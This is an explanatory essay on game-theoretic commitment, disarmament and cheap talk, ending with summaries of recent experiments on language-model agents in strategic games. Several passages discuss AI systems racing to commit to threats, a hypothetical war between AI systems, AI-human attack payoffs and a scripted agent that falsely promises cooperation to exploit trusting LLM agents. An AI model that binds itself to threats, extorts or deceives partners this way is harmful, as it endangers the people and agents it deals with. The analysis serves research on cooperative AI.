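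The answers to the last two questions usually go together. If A gives B a free licence to its patents, A can no longer sue B over them, and B can check this in advance by reading the licence. If A keeps its right to sue and promises to pay a fine for using it, B can't check in advance that A won't sue, and may already have lost 5 when it finds out. Removing the ability is safer for B, but A may lose more by it, because many harmful actions have other uses. A licence for B alone still lets A sue other companies, but an army that scraps its tanks can't use them against anybody. If A could secretly restore the ability, B would have to keep checking.

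### One-sided promises

Renou (2009), in *Commitment games*, examined what players can achieve when each restricts itself without a contract. In the first stage, both players choose at the same time which of their actions to keep. They then play the game with what is left. Ishii (2022), in *Commitment games revisited*, illustrates the idea with this game:

| | Column plays a | Column plays b |
|---|---|---|
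| Row plays a | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays b | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row does better with b whatever Column does. Column expects this and also plays b, so each gets 1. But if Row rules out b in the first stage, Column would get 2 from a and 0 from b, so it plays a and each gets 2. Row gains by giving up its best action because this changes Column's reply, and Row doesn't need a promise from Column.

The bad outcome is still possible. If both players commit to b, neither can gain by keeping a, because the other will play b anyway.

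The original example with A and B is less favourable, because if A alone gives up its suits, B's best reply is to keep its threat, and A falls from 0 to -1. Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2010), in *Bilateral commitment*, found that in all but exceptional games, the outcomes two players can reach through such self-restrictions are inefficient, meaning both could do better. They also found that restricting oneself step by step doesn't help, but Ishii shows that it can when the number of actions is finite. In one of his games, the players can reach at most 2 each with a single stage of definite commitments, but 9 and 10 with four stages.

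For a one-sided promise to work, the other player must see it before acting. If Column couldn't see whether Row had ruled out b, Row would keep b, Column would expect this, and both would again get 1. According to *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995), even slight noise in what the second mover observes eliminates the first mover's advantage. If Column is certain that Row has ruled out b, it will dismiss any report to the contrary as an error and play a, so Row may as well keep b. The argument depends on Column's certainty, but it suggests that a promise is more secure if something reacts automatically to evidence of a breach.

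### Promises that depend on the other's promise

Suppose each company instructs a lawyer to give up its right to sue if the other company has signed the same instruction, and otherwise to bind the company to its threat. The payoffs are then as follows, with A's first:

| | B signs | B keeps its threat |
|---|---|---|
| A signs | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A keeps its threat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Signing can't leave an agent worse off than keeping its threat, and the agent gains 2 if the other signs too. There is still an equilibrium in which neither signs, but neither agent has a reason to fear signing first.

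Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, developed a general model of such promises. Each player chooses a commitment device, which selects the player's action in response to the other player's device. Their example is a divorce in which each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer, a tough lawyer or no lawyer, so the devices are voluntary. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other spouse does. In any two-player game, a suitable set of devices lets the players reach in equilibrium every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least its security level.

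Two conditional promises can contradict each other or leave the outcome undetermined if each depends on what the other player does. If two shops both advertise that they will undercut any competitor by 50 dollars, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. If two players each promise to match what the other does, they may both cooperate or both defect. Kalai and colleagues avoid these problems by requiring each device to respond to the other device instead of the action it produces. The lawyers' instructions should therefore refer to the document that the other company has signed, not to whether the other company will disarm.

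Each lawyer must be able to read the other side's document to tell a real promise from a bluff, but the arrangement can survive occasional misreadings. Suppose each lawyer overlooks a matching signature with probability m, and mistakes a refusal for a signature equally often. If both companies sign, each expects 2 × (1 - m). A company that refuses while the other signs gets 3 with probability m and otherwise 0, so signing is better as long as m is below 0.4. Misreadings do less damage here than in the one-sided case because the lawyer acts on what it reads, even if its client would have dismissed it as an error. But signing is no longer entirely safe, because a lawyer who mistakes a refusal for a signature leaves its client with -1.

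### Programs that read each other

Software can make the promise binding without a lawyer. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz 2004), each player submits a computer program that chooses the player's action and can read the other programs. This uses von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a text that other programs can read. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate. If only one does, that program defects, and the other player gets at most the payoff for mutual defection.

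Tennenholtz extends the result to any game and any number of players. If one player submits a different program, the others choose the actions that limit that player's payoff most. But the programs randomise independently, so players can get less than they would by coordinating. Kalai and colleagues describe a game in which two players each choose whether to fight or give way. They get 2 each if both fight and nothing if both give way. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If they toss a coin that both can see to decide who gives way, each gets 5 on average. If they randomise independently with the same probability of fighting, each can average at most 3.125.

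The programs must be able to read each other in full, and each must be guaranteed to finish running. Comparing texts is also fragile, because an extra space in one program makes both players defect. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, use the logic of provability to build programs that can cooperate without identical code. Roughly, such a program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate.

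Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. Each simulation may start another, but each also has a chance of ending the chain, so the chain eventually ends. Two copies always cooperate, because the last simulation in the chain cooperates and every earlier level copies it. If A and B used such programs to decide whether to give up their suits, an agent that always kept its threat would get 3 with probability ε and otherwise 0. Using the program would get it 2, which is better as long as ε is below 2/3.

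### When an inspection reveals too much

Agents often have secrets that matter for the agreement. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries on the verge of war over a territory. Country 1 proposes how to divide it, but doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong. If country 1 thinks it probably isn't, it offers too little, and a strong country 2 fights.

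Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 wouldn't guess which place to attack, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one, but it would attack the weak point if it knew where it was. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war takes place even though Country 2 could have proved its strength.

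DiGiovanni and Clifton propose devices that make disclosure conditional as well. Country 2's device reveals its secrets only if country 1's device is bound to carry out the agreed settlement, which would include leaving the weak point alone. Otherwise, country 2 reveals nothing and can still punish. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with such devices can always reach an efficient outcome in equilibrium, which isn't true of agents that can only disclose unconditionally. They also extend Oesterheld's program to this setting, but this makes it slightly exploitable.

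If A can't verify B's device, this protection fails and disclosure is dangerous again. Letting A read the device is also a problem, because B's code may contain the information that B wants to keep secret until A has committed itself. One suggestion is to place copies of both agents in a secure box, where they can read each other's full code but may report only the resulting decisions. If a copy tries to send out anything that the other agent's device has withheld, the box deletes its contents.

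### How large the penalty has to be

If agents can neither read each other's code nor remove the harmful action, the promise depends on a penalty. Let F be the penalty and d the probability that somebody detects a breach and proves it. An agent with spite s gains s × h - c by doing harm. With s = 0.6, this is 0.6 × 5 - 1 = 2, so the penalty deters the agent only if

d × F > 2.

If d is 0.5, the penalty must exceed 4. A smaller penalty is enough if it goes to the victim, because the spiteful agent also dislikes the victim's gain. Each unit the agent pays then lowers the agent's utility by 1 + s = 1.6, so the penalty must exceed 2/(0.5 × 1.6) = 2.5.

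| Probability of detecting and proving a breach | Penalty must exceed, if paid to a third party | Penalty must exceed, if paid to the victim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 12.5 |

Paying the victim also gives it a reason to report breaches, but may tempt it to invent some. Suppose the enforcer convicts an innocent agent with probability w. Breaking the agreement then raises an agent's chance of conviction by only d - w, so F must exceed 2/(d - w) if F goes to a third party. With d = 0.5 and w = 0.1, F must exceed 5. An innocent agent then expects to lose about 0.5, a quarter of what an agent without spite gains from the agreement.

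An agent without spite isn't tempted to do harm, since it would only lose 1 by doing so. But if A has disarmed and then binds itself to its threat again, B will hold back and A will gain e = 1. A ban on harm alone would miss this, since nobody does any harm as long as the threat works. The ban would only mean that A has to stake more than c + d × F to be believed, instead of more than c. With F = 4 and d = 0.5, that is more than 3 instead of more than 1. The agreement should therefore also ban threats, with a penalty above 1/d. Threats should be easier to detect than harm, since a threat is useless unless its target knows about it. They may still be difficult to prove, because A can hint at what it will do without putting it in writing.

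The agent must also be able to pay the penalty. If d is 0.1, a penalty above 20 is more than ten times what the agreement is worth to either company, and improving detection may be cheaper than finding someone to guarantee that sum. The agents can instead leave a deposit with a third party before play begins.

A deposit scheme can have weaknesses of its own. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) compares two escrow schemes that hold a buyer's payment during a sale. Both serve the same purpose, but in one, a seller who can commit through a self-executing program can force the buyer to dispute the delivery of an item that did arrive, and the buyer then loses its deposit.

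### The case against making commitment easier

Anything that helps agents make binding promises also helps them make credible threats. Landis and Schwartzbach describe an agent that can extort a coin from another if it can bind itself to trigger nuclear annihilation if the other refuses.

In the original example, the ability to commit lowers each agent's payoff from 2 to 0, and a conditional promise at best restores it to 2. The ability to commit leaves the agents better off only if e is greater than b, because effective threats then protect them.

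The power to commit may also start a race to commit first. *The Commitment Races problem*, a post by Daniel Kokotajlo, is about agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and disregard how a situation came about. Such agents will threaten others they expect to give in, and will give in to credible threats themselves. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has committed to. "First" here refers to what the agents know about each other, not necessarily to clock time.

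Suppose A and B can either commit at once to launching and punishing, or wait and sign a conditional promise:

| | B commits at once | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A commits at once | -4, -4 | 3, -1 |
| A waits | -1, 3 | 2, 2 |

An agent that expects the other to wait does better by committing immediately. In the equilibrium where both randomise in the same way, each commits immediately with probability 1/4 and has an expected payoff of 1.25, compared with 2 if both waited. In one encounter out of 16, both commit immediately and each gets -4.

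*The Commitment Races problem* describes two AI systems that decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas about which demands count as bullying, and when they meet years later, they end up in an all-out war. Kokotajlo argues that the advantage of being early pushes systems to commit before they have thought enough, so even intelligent ones may fail to foresee the war and choose better commitments. Programs can also bind themselves for life by changing their own code. People find this hard to do, so the fact that they rarely carry out devastating threats today may not be a good guide to how AI systems would behave. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is big. His argument also assumes that an agent can make its commitments visible to the other. If the other sees them only unreliably, it has less reason to give in, and there is less to gain from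 committing first. The same unreliability would weaken promises to disarm.

Even promises to pay can make the outcome of a game worse. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, illustrate this result by the economists Jackson and Wilkie with a version of chicken. The total payoff is highest when Row swerves and Column goes straight, which gives Row 1 and Column 2. But Row can promise to pay Column 20 if this happens. That outcome would then leave Row with −19, so Column knows that Row will go straight, and swerves. Row gets 2, Column gets 0, and Row pays nothing.

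Geffner and colleagues propose a remedy that resembles gradual disarmament. Players make their promises over several rounds, with a cap on the promises in each round, and any player can end the process after a round. In one of their games, the players start from an equilibrium worth 0 to each and would like to reach an outcome worth 10 to the first player and -3 to the second. In each of six rounds, the first player promises to pay the second 1 if they reach that outcome, which changes its payoffs to 4 and 3. If either player departs from this plan, both return to the original equilibrium, which no single promise is large enough to upset. Geffner and colleagues prove that, except in some unusual games, players can divide the largest total payoff in any way that makes everyone better off than in the original equilibrium.

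The same idea could slow down a race to threaten. A has to stake more than c = 1 for its threat to be credible. If the rules capped A's stake at 0.5 per round, B could end the process after the first round, before the threat became credible. The cap protects B only if A can't commit itself somewhere else.

A designer can also test in advance whether letting players commit would change a game. Landis and Schwartzbach call a game resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when players can commit, whatever order they commit in. A computer can check this efficiently for two players who take turns and see each other's moves, but the problem is hard in general. If a game is resilient when all its players can commit, it is also resilient when only some of them can. Someone who plans to let AI agents use self-executing contracts could therefore start by checking the case where every agent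 can commit.

### Who could enforce a promise by an AI system

If A and B are companies that use AI agents to negotiate, the companies can sign the agreement themselves, and a court can make them pay if they break it. This doesn't work for an AI system that pursues its own goals and that no owner reliably controls. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the threat of legal sanctions would do little to deter such a system if people want to shut it down anyway. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations can. A court could then at least take property from a system that broke its agreement.

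The most obvious contract, a promise by humans and AI systems not to attack each other, would be worthless because a successful attack might leave no court to hear the case. Salib and Goldstein instead rely on small trades that a court could enforce, such as people providing computing power in exchange for a new vaccine. In their model, a surprise attack on a peaceful opponent is worth 5,000 to the attacker and leaves the other side with 0. If both attack, each gets 1,000. A trade brings each side 3, and an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than an attack would have brought it. This gives both sides a reason to keep the peace even if no court could punish an attack.

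This reason weakens as future trade becomes less likely. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if there is a probability r after each trade that trade ends for some unrelated reason, the total expected value of trading is 3/r, which exceeds 5,000 only if r is below 0.06 percent. With one trade a day, the risk of trade ending can be as high as about 20 percent a year, but with one trade a month it can be only about 0.7 percent. If the risk is higher, adding more trades can't raise the total above 5,000.

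Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, but they expect the two sides to choose trade because it can become so valuable. How valuable it must be depends on how likely each side thinks the other is to attack. If trading is worth 6,000, a side should attack once it puts the probability of being attacked above 1/2. At 10,000, the threshold is 5/6, and at just over 5,000, even a small probability is enough to justify attacking.

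Another objection is that the model keeps the value of an attack fixed. As AI systems become more capable, they may lose less by attacking, and human labour may be worth less to them. Salib and Goldstein reply that trade can benefit both sides long after AI systems are better than humans at every task. But the gain from trade may still be smaller than what a system could seize by force. Property would also let an AI system back its threats as well as its promises. A court would refuse to enforce a contract made for extortion, but a self-executing program would carry it out.

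Salib and Goldstein support their proposal with evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today, and Israelis who were randomly given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But these are groups of humans who could not do without everyone else's labour, so the evidence is a weak guide to how a far more capable system would behave.

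Technical enforcement would avoid the need for a court, but DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither AI systems nor human institutions had the transparency and commitment ability that their devices require. Smart contracts provide some of both. Landis and Schwartzbach explain that once such a program is running on a blockchain, its creator no longer controls it, and in most cases anyone can read it. It can hold a deposit and pay it out under fixed conditions. It can also check whether another agent has deployed a particular contract, without analyzing what that contract does. But it can't detect whether A has sued B unless somebody reports it, and it binds only the assets A has placed under its control.

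A neural network's behaviour is much harder to verify. Anyone can see from the text of Tennenholtz's program that it will cooperate with a copy of itself. Two copies of a neural network could confirm that their files match, but this would not show how they will behave. A network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, and its behaviour depends on the instructions and tools it receives. An agent would also have to prove that the code it shows is the code that governs its behaviour. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained systems will be able to understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

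An agreement between companies that use such systems is therefore safer if it keeps the harmful action out of the AI agents' reach. For instance, A and B could require an outside trustee's signature before either company's agent can file a patent suit. Each company would then only have to check the trustee and the filing procedure.

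## Talking first: reducing losses from not knowing what the other will do

Even if no contract, program or penalty can bind A and B, they can still talk before they act. Talk doesn't change their payoffs, so it can help only by changing what each expects the other to do. This matters when they face strategic uncertainty, meaning that neither knows what the other will do, even if both know or nearly know the payoffs.

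In Schelling's example, a man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun, and meets an armed burglar. Both would be content for the burglar to leave quietly, and neither gains anything by shooting except protection from being shot. But the burglar may shoot because he fears the man is about to, and the man may shoot because he suspects the burglar has this fear.

### How agents that prefer peace end up fighting

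Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, built a model of this kind of fear. Let A and B again be companies with patents, but with new payoffs. They currently leave each other alone, which brings each of them 1 a year. Income a year later counts for 0.9 as much, so permanent peace is worth V = 1/(1 - 0.9) = 10. Each year, either company can file a surprise suit. This ends the peace for good, and what each company then gets in total depends on who sued:

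- F = 8 for a company that sues a peaceful rival;
- W = 4 for each company if both sue at once;
- S = 1 for a company that stays peaceful while its rival sues.

If both companies know these payoffs exactly, peace is an equilibrium whenever V ≥ F. A company that expects its rival to stay peaceful gets 10 by doing the same and 8 by suing. W and S don't matter, because nobody expects a suit. (It is also an equilibrium for both to sue, since a company that expects a suit gets 4 by suing and 1 by waiting.)

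Now suppose each company has only an estimate of what peace is worth and can't see its rival's estimate. The estimates are very accurate but differ slightly. A company that values peace at less than 8 sues whatever it expects its rival to do. A company whose estimate is just above 8 has to allow for the chance that its rival's estimate is just below 8, so it sues too. This gives a company with a slightly higher estimate a reason to sue, and so on for higher estimates.

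To find where this chain stops, consider a company whose estimate is exactly at the point where both companies would switch from suing to peace. Its rival's estimate is as likely to be lower as higher, so the probability that the rival sues is one half. Staying peaceful then yields (V + S)/2 on average and suing yields (F + W)/2. Peace is better only if

V - F > W - S.

The left side is what a company loses by attacking a peaceful rival, and the right side is what it gains by attacking a rival that attacks. In the example, the loss is 2 and the gain is 3, so peace fails. The chain continues up to F + W - S = 11, so two companies that both value peace at about 10 sue each other, and each gets 4.

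Chassang and Padro i Miquel prove that this happens however small the errors in the estimates are. The chain of reasoning needs a starting point, so there must be some chance, however remote, that peace is worth less than 8. Real companies may not reason through so many steps, but the same payoffs also determine how much distrust a company can tolerate. If p is the probability that the rival sues, staying peaceful is better only if (1 - p) × 2 > p × 3, which means p must be below 0.4. A company that has no idea what its rival will do, and so sets p at 0.5, should sue.

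When the condition is met, the companies can avoid suing each other even if each has a little doubt about what the other will do. Peace isn't guaranteed, though, because both may still sue if each is sure that the other will.

### Why some disarmament may help and more may hurt

Suppose both companies give up the right to ask a court to stop the other's sales before a trial. This mainly helps a company that was taken by surprise, so S rises from 1 to 4. W rises from 4 to 5. F rises from 8 to 8.5 because a company that sues first now has less to fear from a countersuit. If the companies then also give up most of their claims for damages, suing first carries almost no risk, and F rises to 11.

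| | F | W | S | V - F | W - S | Is peace possible if payoffs are known? | Is it possible with slight uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disarmament | 8 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Yes | No |
| Partial disarmament | 8.5 | 5 | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Further disarmament | 11 | any | any | -1 | any | No | No |

The first step makes peace more robust, even though it makes a surprise suit more tempting. It makes such a suit much less damaging to the victim, so a company can now stay peaceful as long as it puts the probability of being sued below 0.6 instead of 0.4. Someone who assumed that the companies knew each other's payoffs exactly would advise against even this step because of the added temptation. In general, a step makes peace more robust if it raises S by more than it raises F and W together. Here, S rises by 3, and F and W rise by 1.5 in total. The agents should therefore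 first give up the weapons that do most of their damage to an unprepared victim, and keep enough of the others to make an attack unprofitable.

The effect of disarming also depends on how destructive the weapons are at the start. If both sides have weapons that would destroy everything, striking first makes little difference, so W - S is close to 0 and F is very low. Chassang and Padro i Miquel conclude that very destructive weapons tend to deter, while weapons of intermediate power may make war more likely. They suggest that this could explain why many people credit nuclear weapons with stopping the Cold War from becoming open war but blame semi-automatic rifles for fuelling civil wars in Africa. If they are right, two sides that reduce very large arsenals may pass through a dangerous middle stage. However, the model leaves out weapons going off by mistake, which is the main reason for wanting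 to reduce such arsenals.

If the two sides differ in strength, the condition becomes

(V - F of A) × (V - F of B) > (W - S of A) × (W - S of B).

Suppose A is much stronger, with F = 9, W = 7 and S = 6.5, and B has F = 5, W = 1 and S = 0.5. The left side of the inequality is 1 × 5 = 5 and the right side is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so peace is possible. With equal strength and no disarmament, the two sides were 4 and 9, so peace failed. Here A has little to fear from a surprise attack, and B would gain little by launching one. But if B were so weak that A could get more than 10 by attacking, peace would fail. In Abbink and colleagues' arms race, strikes were more common when one player had a lasting lead. But players in that game could not strike back after being hit, whereas peace in the model depends on the weaker side being able to inflict serious losses on an attacker.

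The rule about S also applies to outsiders who promise to stop a fight after some delay. If payoffs are known, such a promise only encourages attackers, because it shortens the fight that would punish them. Under uncertainty, the promise may support peace by limiting the victim's losses. According to the model, this works best if the victim's position would otherwise keep getting worse. If victims can recover and retaliate effectively, a late intervention mostly protects the attacker.

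### Why a promise of peace may carry no information

Suppose each company can send the other a message, such as "I will stay peaceful", before deciding whether to sue. These messages are called cheap talk because they cost nothing to send and don't bind the sender.

The game theorist Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that the receiver may learn nothing from such a message. In his example, two players get 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. A player who doesn't intend to cooperate still gains 1 if the other does, so this player will urge cooperation too. Since players send the same message whatever they intend, it shouldn't make the receiver any surer that the other will cooperate. The receiver should cooperate only if they are more than 87.5 percent sure of that.

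Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, describes the dispute in terms of two properties of messages. A message is self-committing if the sender wants to keep to it once the receiver believes it. It is self-signalling if, roughly, the sender wants the receiver to believe it only when it is true. Joseph Farrell thought that people should believe a self-committing message, while Aumann required it to be self-signalling too.

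A's promise of peace is self-committing if V ≥ F, because if B believes it, A does at least as well by keeping it as by breaking it. But it isn't self-signalling, because A wants B to believe it even when A intends to sue. A then gets 8 if B stays peaceful and only 4 if B sues. A promise of peace fails Aumann's test whenever F > W, that is, when an attacker prefers an unsuspecting victim. Chassang and Padro i Miquel assume F > W throughout their model, so Aumann's objection applies to every conflict the model describes.

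In 1996, Farrell and Matthew Rabin acknowledged that the objection had force but suspected that talk would bring the players to the better outcome anyway. One argument in their favour is that if A expects B to believe the promise, A gets 10 by keeping it and only 8 by breaking it. A would break it only if it had already decided to sue because it didn't trust B, and hadn't reconsidered after the exchange. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether agents choose their action before or after they talk.

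A message doesn't have to be fully reliable to help. Suppose B initially thinks that A will sue with probability 0.5. If A intends peace, it always says so, and if it intends to sue, it promises peace with probability m. After hearing the promise, B puts the probability of a suit at

0.5m/(0.5 + 0.5m) = m/(1 + m).

This probability is below 0.4 if m is below 2/3. B can therefore stay peaceful if more than a third of those who intend to attack would be too honest or too careless to promise peace. If all of them lie, m is 1 and the probability stays at 0.5.

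Even if both sides are honest, adding a round of messages to a game doesn't by itself make coordination the only predicted outcome, as Lo points out. If B ignores all messages, A has no reason to choose its words carefully, and B is then right to ignore words that mean nothing. The agents also need some shared understanding that words have their usual meaning.

### When reassurance makes things worse

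Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström showed in 2004 that talking can help two players avoid an arms race. In their model, each player decides whether to acquire new weapons without knowing the other's type. Nearly every type would be happiest if neither player armed, but would arm if it expected the other to. A small fraction of types prefer to arm whatever the other does. Some players arm because they fear meeting one of these types, which gives others a reason to arm too. Under some conditions, an arms race is certain in the only equilibrium without communication. If players who always want weapons are rare enough, cheap talk makes another equilibrium possible in which the probability of an arms race is close to zero.

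This result shows that talk can help, but players may still ignore each other's messages. The result also depends on the model. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, a later article by Baliga and Sjöström (2019), mentions that Acharya and Ramsay (2013) found that communication might not defuse tensions in a global game, the type of model that Chassang and Padro i Miquel also use.

Baliga and Sjöström distinguish conflicts in which fear makes a player aggressive from those in which lack of fear does. A surprise suit is the first kind, since the more B fears that A will sue, the more willing B is to sue. The race to commit in the previous section is the second kind. B holds back only because it fears that both will commit, which leaves each with -4. If A assures B that it will wait, B gets 3 by committing immediately and 2 by waiting, so the assurance gives B a reason to commit.

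In their own model, two players dispute a territory, and each can make a demand from which it can't back down. Fear drives the conflict if fighting would do the players little harm, the player who moves first has a large advantage, and each additional piece of land is worth less than the one before. If fighting would do them great harm, lack of fear drives the conflict instead, because each player is tempted to make a demand in the expectation that the other will give way. They add that fear can drive even a very harmful conflict if a surprise attack leads to war automatically. According to earlier work by the same two economists, extremists outside the dispute can start a fear-driven conflict by sending hostile messages. They can't do this when lack of fear drives the conflict, but outside pacifists can then prevent a fight by persuading one side to back down.

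Someone who sets up talks should therefore first ask what each agent would do if it were certain the other was peaceful. If an agent would attack in that case, the talks should not try to reassure it that the other is peaceful.

### What people do after talking

Experiments suggest that Farrell and Rabin were right about people in many cases, but that Aumann's objection also has some force. In 1992, Russell Cooper and colleagues studied games in which one equilibrium was better for both players and another was safer. When both players could announce what they planned to do, they reached the better equilibrium far more reliably than without communication. Announcements by just one player did not ensure this, possibly because the speaker still didn't know whether the listener would cooperate.

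*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) tested Aumann's argument more directly. As in earlier experiments, players who couldn't communicate ended up in the worse equilibrium, and communication moved them towards the better one. But agreements were fragile when the payoffs made each player strictly prefer that the other cooperate, regardless of their own choice, as Aumann had argued.

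People also respond to words when standard theory gives them no reason to. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compares cheap talk with information about what the other player did in the previous round. Players took both into account in chicken, in a stag hunt (where cooperating is best if the other player cooperates but risky otherwise), and in a prisoner's dilemma, where a promise to cooperate should not affect a selfish player.

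Many people dislike breaking promises. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg (2006) studied a game in which one person decides whether to trust another, who can then make more money by betraying that trust. The first person can't be sure whether a bad result came from betrayal or bad luck. Promises still made the first person more likely to trust and the second less likely to betray. Charness and Dufwenberg attribute this to guilt, arguing that people don't want to let down those they believe are counting on them.

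In the patent example, fairly little guilt would be enough. Suppose a company's managers lose g in utility if they promise peace and then sue a rival that kept its own promise. This lowers F from 8 to 8 - g, so peace is possible under slight uncertainty if 2 + g > 3, that is, if g is above 1. The promise is no longer cheap talk in the strict sense, because breaking it lowers the managers' utility. It is still weak protection if the stakes are much higher than the amounts people play for in a laboratory, and an artificial agent may not feel any guilt.

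### Messages and steady play in small language models

Researchers have begun to repeat such experiments with language models. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), pairs of agents played one of four games for ten rounds, including a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. The agents ran on four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The prompts framed each game in six ways, for example as business or international relations. In half of the pairs, each agent sent the other a one-sentence, non-binding message before every round. Each combination of game, model, framing and message condition had 100 pairs, for a total of 19,200.

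Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent of the time with them. Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and framing. They made it less steady in five, all of which presented the game as a social or team situation.

This large effect probably has little to do with fear of the other agent. Two of the models, Qwen and Granite, switched in more than 90 percent of cases without messages, even in a game called Harmony, where cooperating is better whatever the other agent does, so there is nothing to fear. In most pairs of these models, both agents alternated between the two actions. Lorè and colleagues consider the possibility that the models just tend not to repeat their last action. For the other two models, messages reduced switching by only 14.5 and 8.3 percentage points.

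The content of the messages also explains only part of the effect. When researchers replayed Qwen's decisions with different text in place of the message, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 points compared with no message, and irrelevant text reduced it by 7.4. For Falcon, irrelevant text reduced switching about as much as the real message did.

Steadier play does not always lead to better outcomes. In the experiment's prisoner's dilemma, an agent gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so two agents that alternate between these outcomes together average 2 per round. Settling on cooperation would raise that average to 3 and settling on defection would lower it to 1, but the measure of switching would be 0 either way. In this experiment, the agents mostly settled on cooperation, and average payoffs rose by 0.40 to 1.04 points per agent per round, depending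 on the game. The evidence of a benefit is this rise in payoffs rather than the fall in switching. Lorè and colleagues warn that switching measures neither the quality of a strategy nor welfare.

An earlier study, *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026), used the same four models but only the prisoner's dilemma. It measured how smoothly the average rate of cooperation changed over time, and found that communication made the change smoother in 17 of 24 combinations. Lorè and Heydari argue that steadiness is valuable even if the agents settle on a poor outcome, because people can then correct it. That may be true of a system with a supervisor, but two agents that carry out their threats in every round are also perfectly steady, and a supervisor may intervene too late. When 50 agents interacted in a random network and could send only one word,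 two of the four models became less steady than with no communication.

The stag hunt comes closest to the patent example, with V = 5, F = 3, W = 1 and S = 0. But V - F is 2 and W - S is 1, so cooperating was already the better choice for an agent that thought its partner equally likely to cooperate or not. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether talking could lead agents to cooperate when the fear of being surprised is stronger.

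### An agent that promises to cooperate and doesn't

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) tested what happens if one agent lies. Four agents, each running on a different model, played a stag hunt for five rounds. Each got 10 if all four hunted the stag. An agent that hunted a hare got 3 whatever the others did, and one that hunted the stag got nothing if anybody else hunted a hare. Before each round, every agent sent the others a single word. In some trials, the researchers replaced one agent with a script that always sent "stag" and then hunted a hare. They ran 20 trials per condition.

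Without the script, all four agents hunted the stag in 77 percent of rounds. With it, the other agents hunted the stag 98 percent of the time in the first round, but only 43 percent in the second. This fall was not a failure of coordination, because the script made the group's success impossible, and an agent that knows somebody will always hunt a hare should do the same. The largest losses came from many agents continuing to trust the messages. On average, the agents facing the script earned 1.5 per round, half of what they would have earned by ignoring the messages and hunting hares from the start.

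Mixtral and DeepSeek usually stopped cooperating for good after the first betrayal, while Qwen and Llama usually kept trying. The models that stopped earned 2.42 per round and the others 0.45. In one transcript, Qwen noted after four failed rounds that one player had repeatedly hunted hares, but it hunted the stag again because the other players' messages sounded cooperative. El Mir and colleagues see this as a security risk because an attacker could exploit agents that trust friendly messages.

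The experiment is weak evidence of how often an agent would choose to lie. A hare hunter gets 3 whether or not the others believe it, so a selfish agent would gain nothing by falsely promising to hunt the stag. In the patent example, by contrast, an attacker gains 4 if its victim believes the promise. Because all four must cooperate, the damage is also larger than it would be if three could succeed without the fourth.

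El Mir and colleagues also restricted which messages each agent could see, without adding a liar. When each agent saw only its two neighbours' messages and the prompt said so, the group succeeded in 5 percent of rounds. When the prompt didn't mention the restriction, it succeeded in every round. They conclude that knowing about hidden messages made the agents suspicious. But the prompt that mentioned the restriction also told agents to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate, and the other prompt also left out the number of players. Even when every agent could see every message, success was 70 percent with the longer prompt and 100 percent with the shorter one, so at least part of the difference comes from the wording.

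### A game that requires 90 percent confidence

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used a game in which cooperation is much riskier. Each of two agents can either answer an easy question for a reward or pay to find out which option is dangerous for the other agent. It can then post a warning. If the warnings are accurate and both agents heed them, the payoffs are as follows:

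| | Partner checks for danger | Partner answers its own question |
|---|---|---|
| Agent checks for danger | 0.55 | -0.10 |
| Agent answers its own question | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Compared with not checking, an agent that checks gains 0.05 if the partner also checks and loses 0.45 if the partner doesn't, so checking is better only if the partner checks with probability above 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.90. In the model of surprise suits, V - F is 0.05 and W - S is 0.45, so mutual checking is an equilibrium but should break down under even slight uncertainty.

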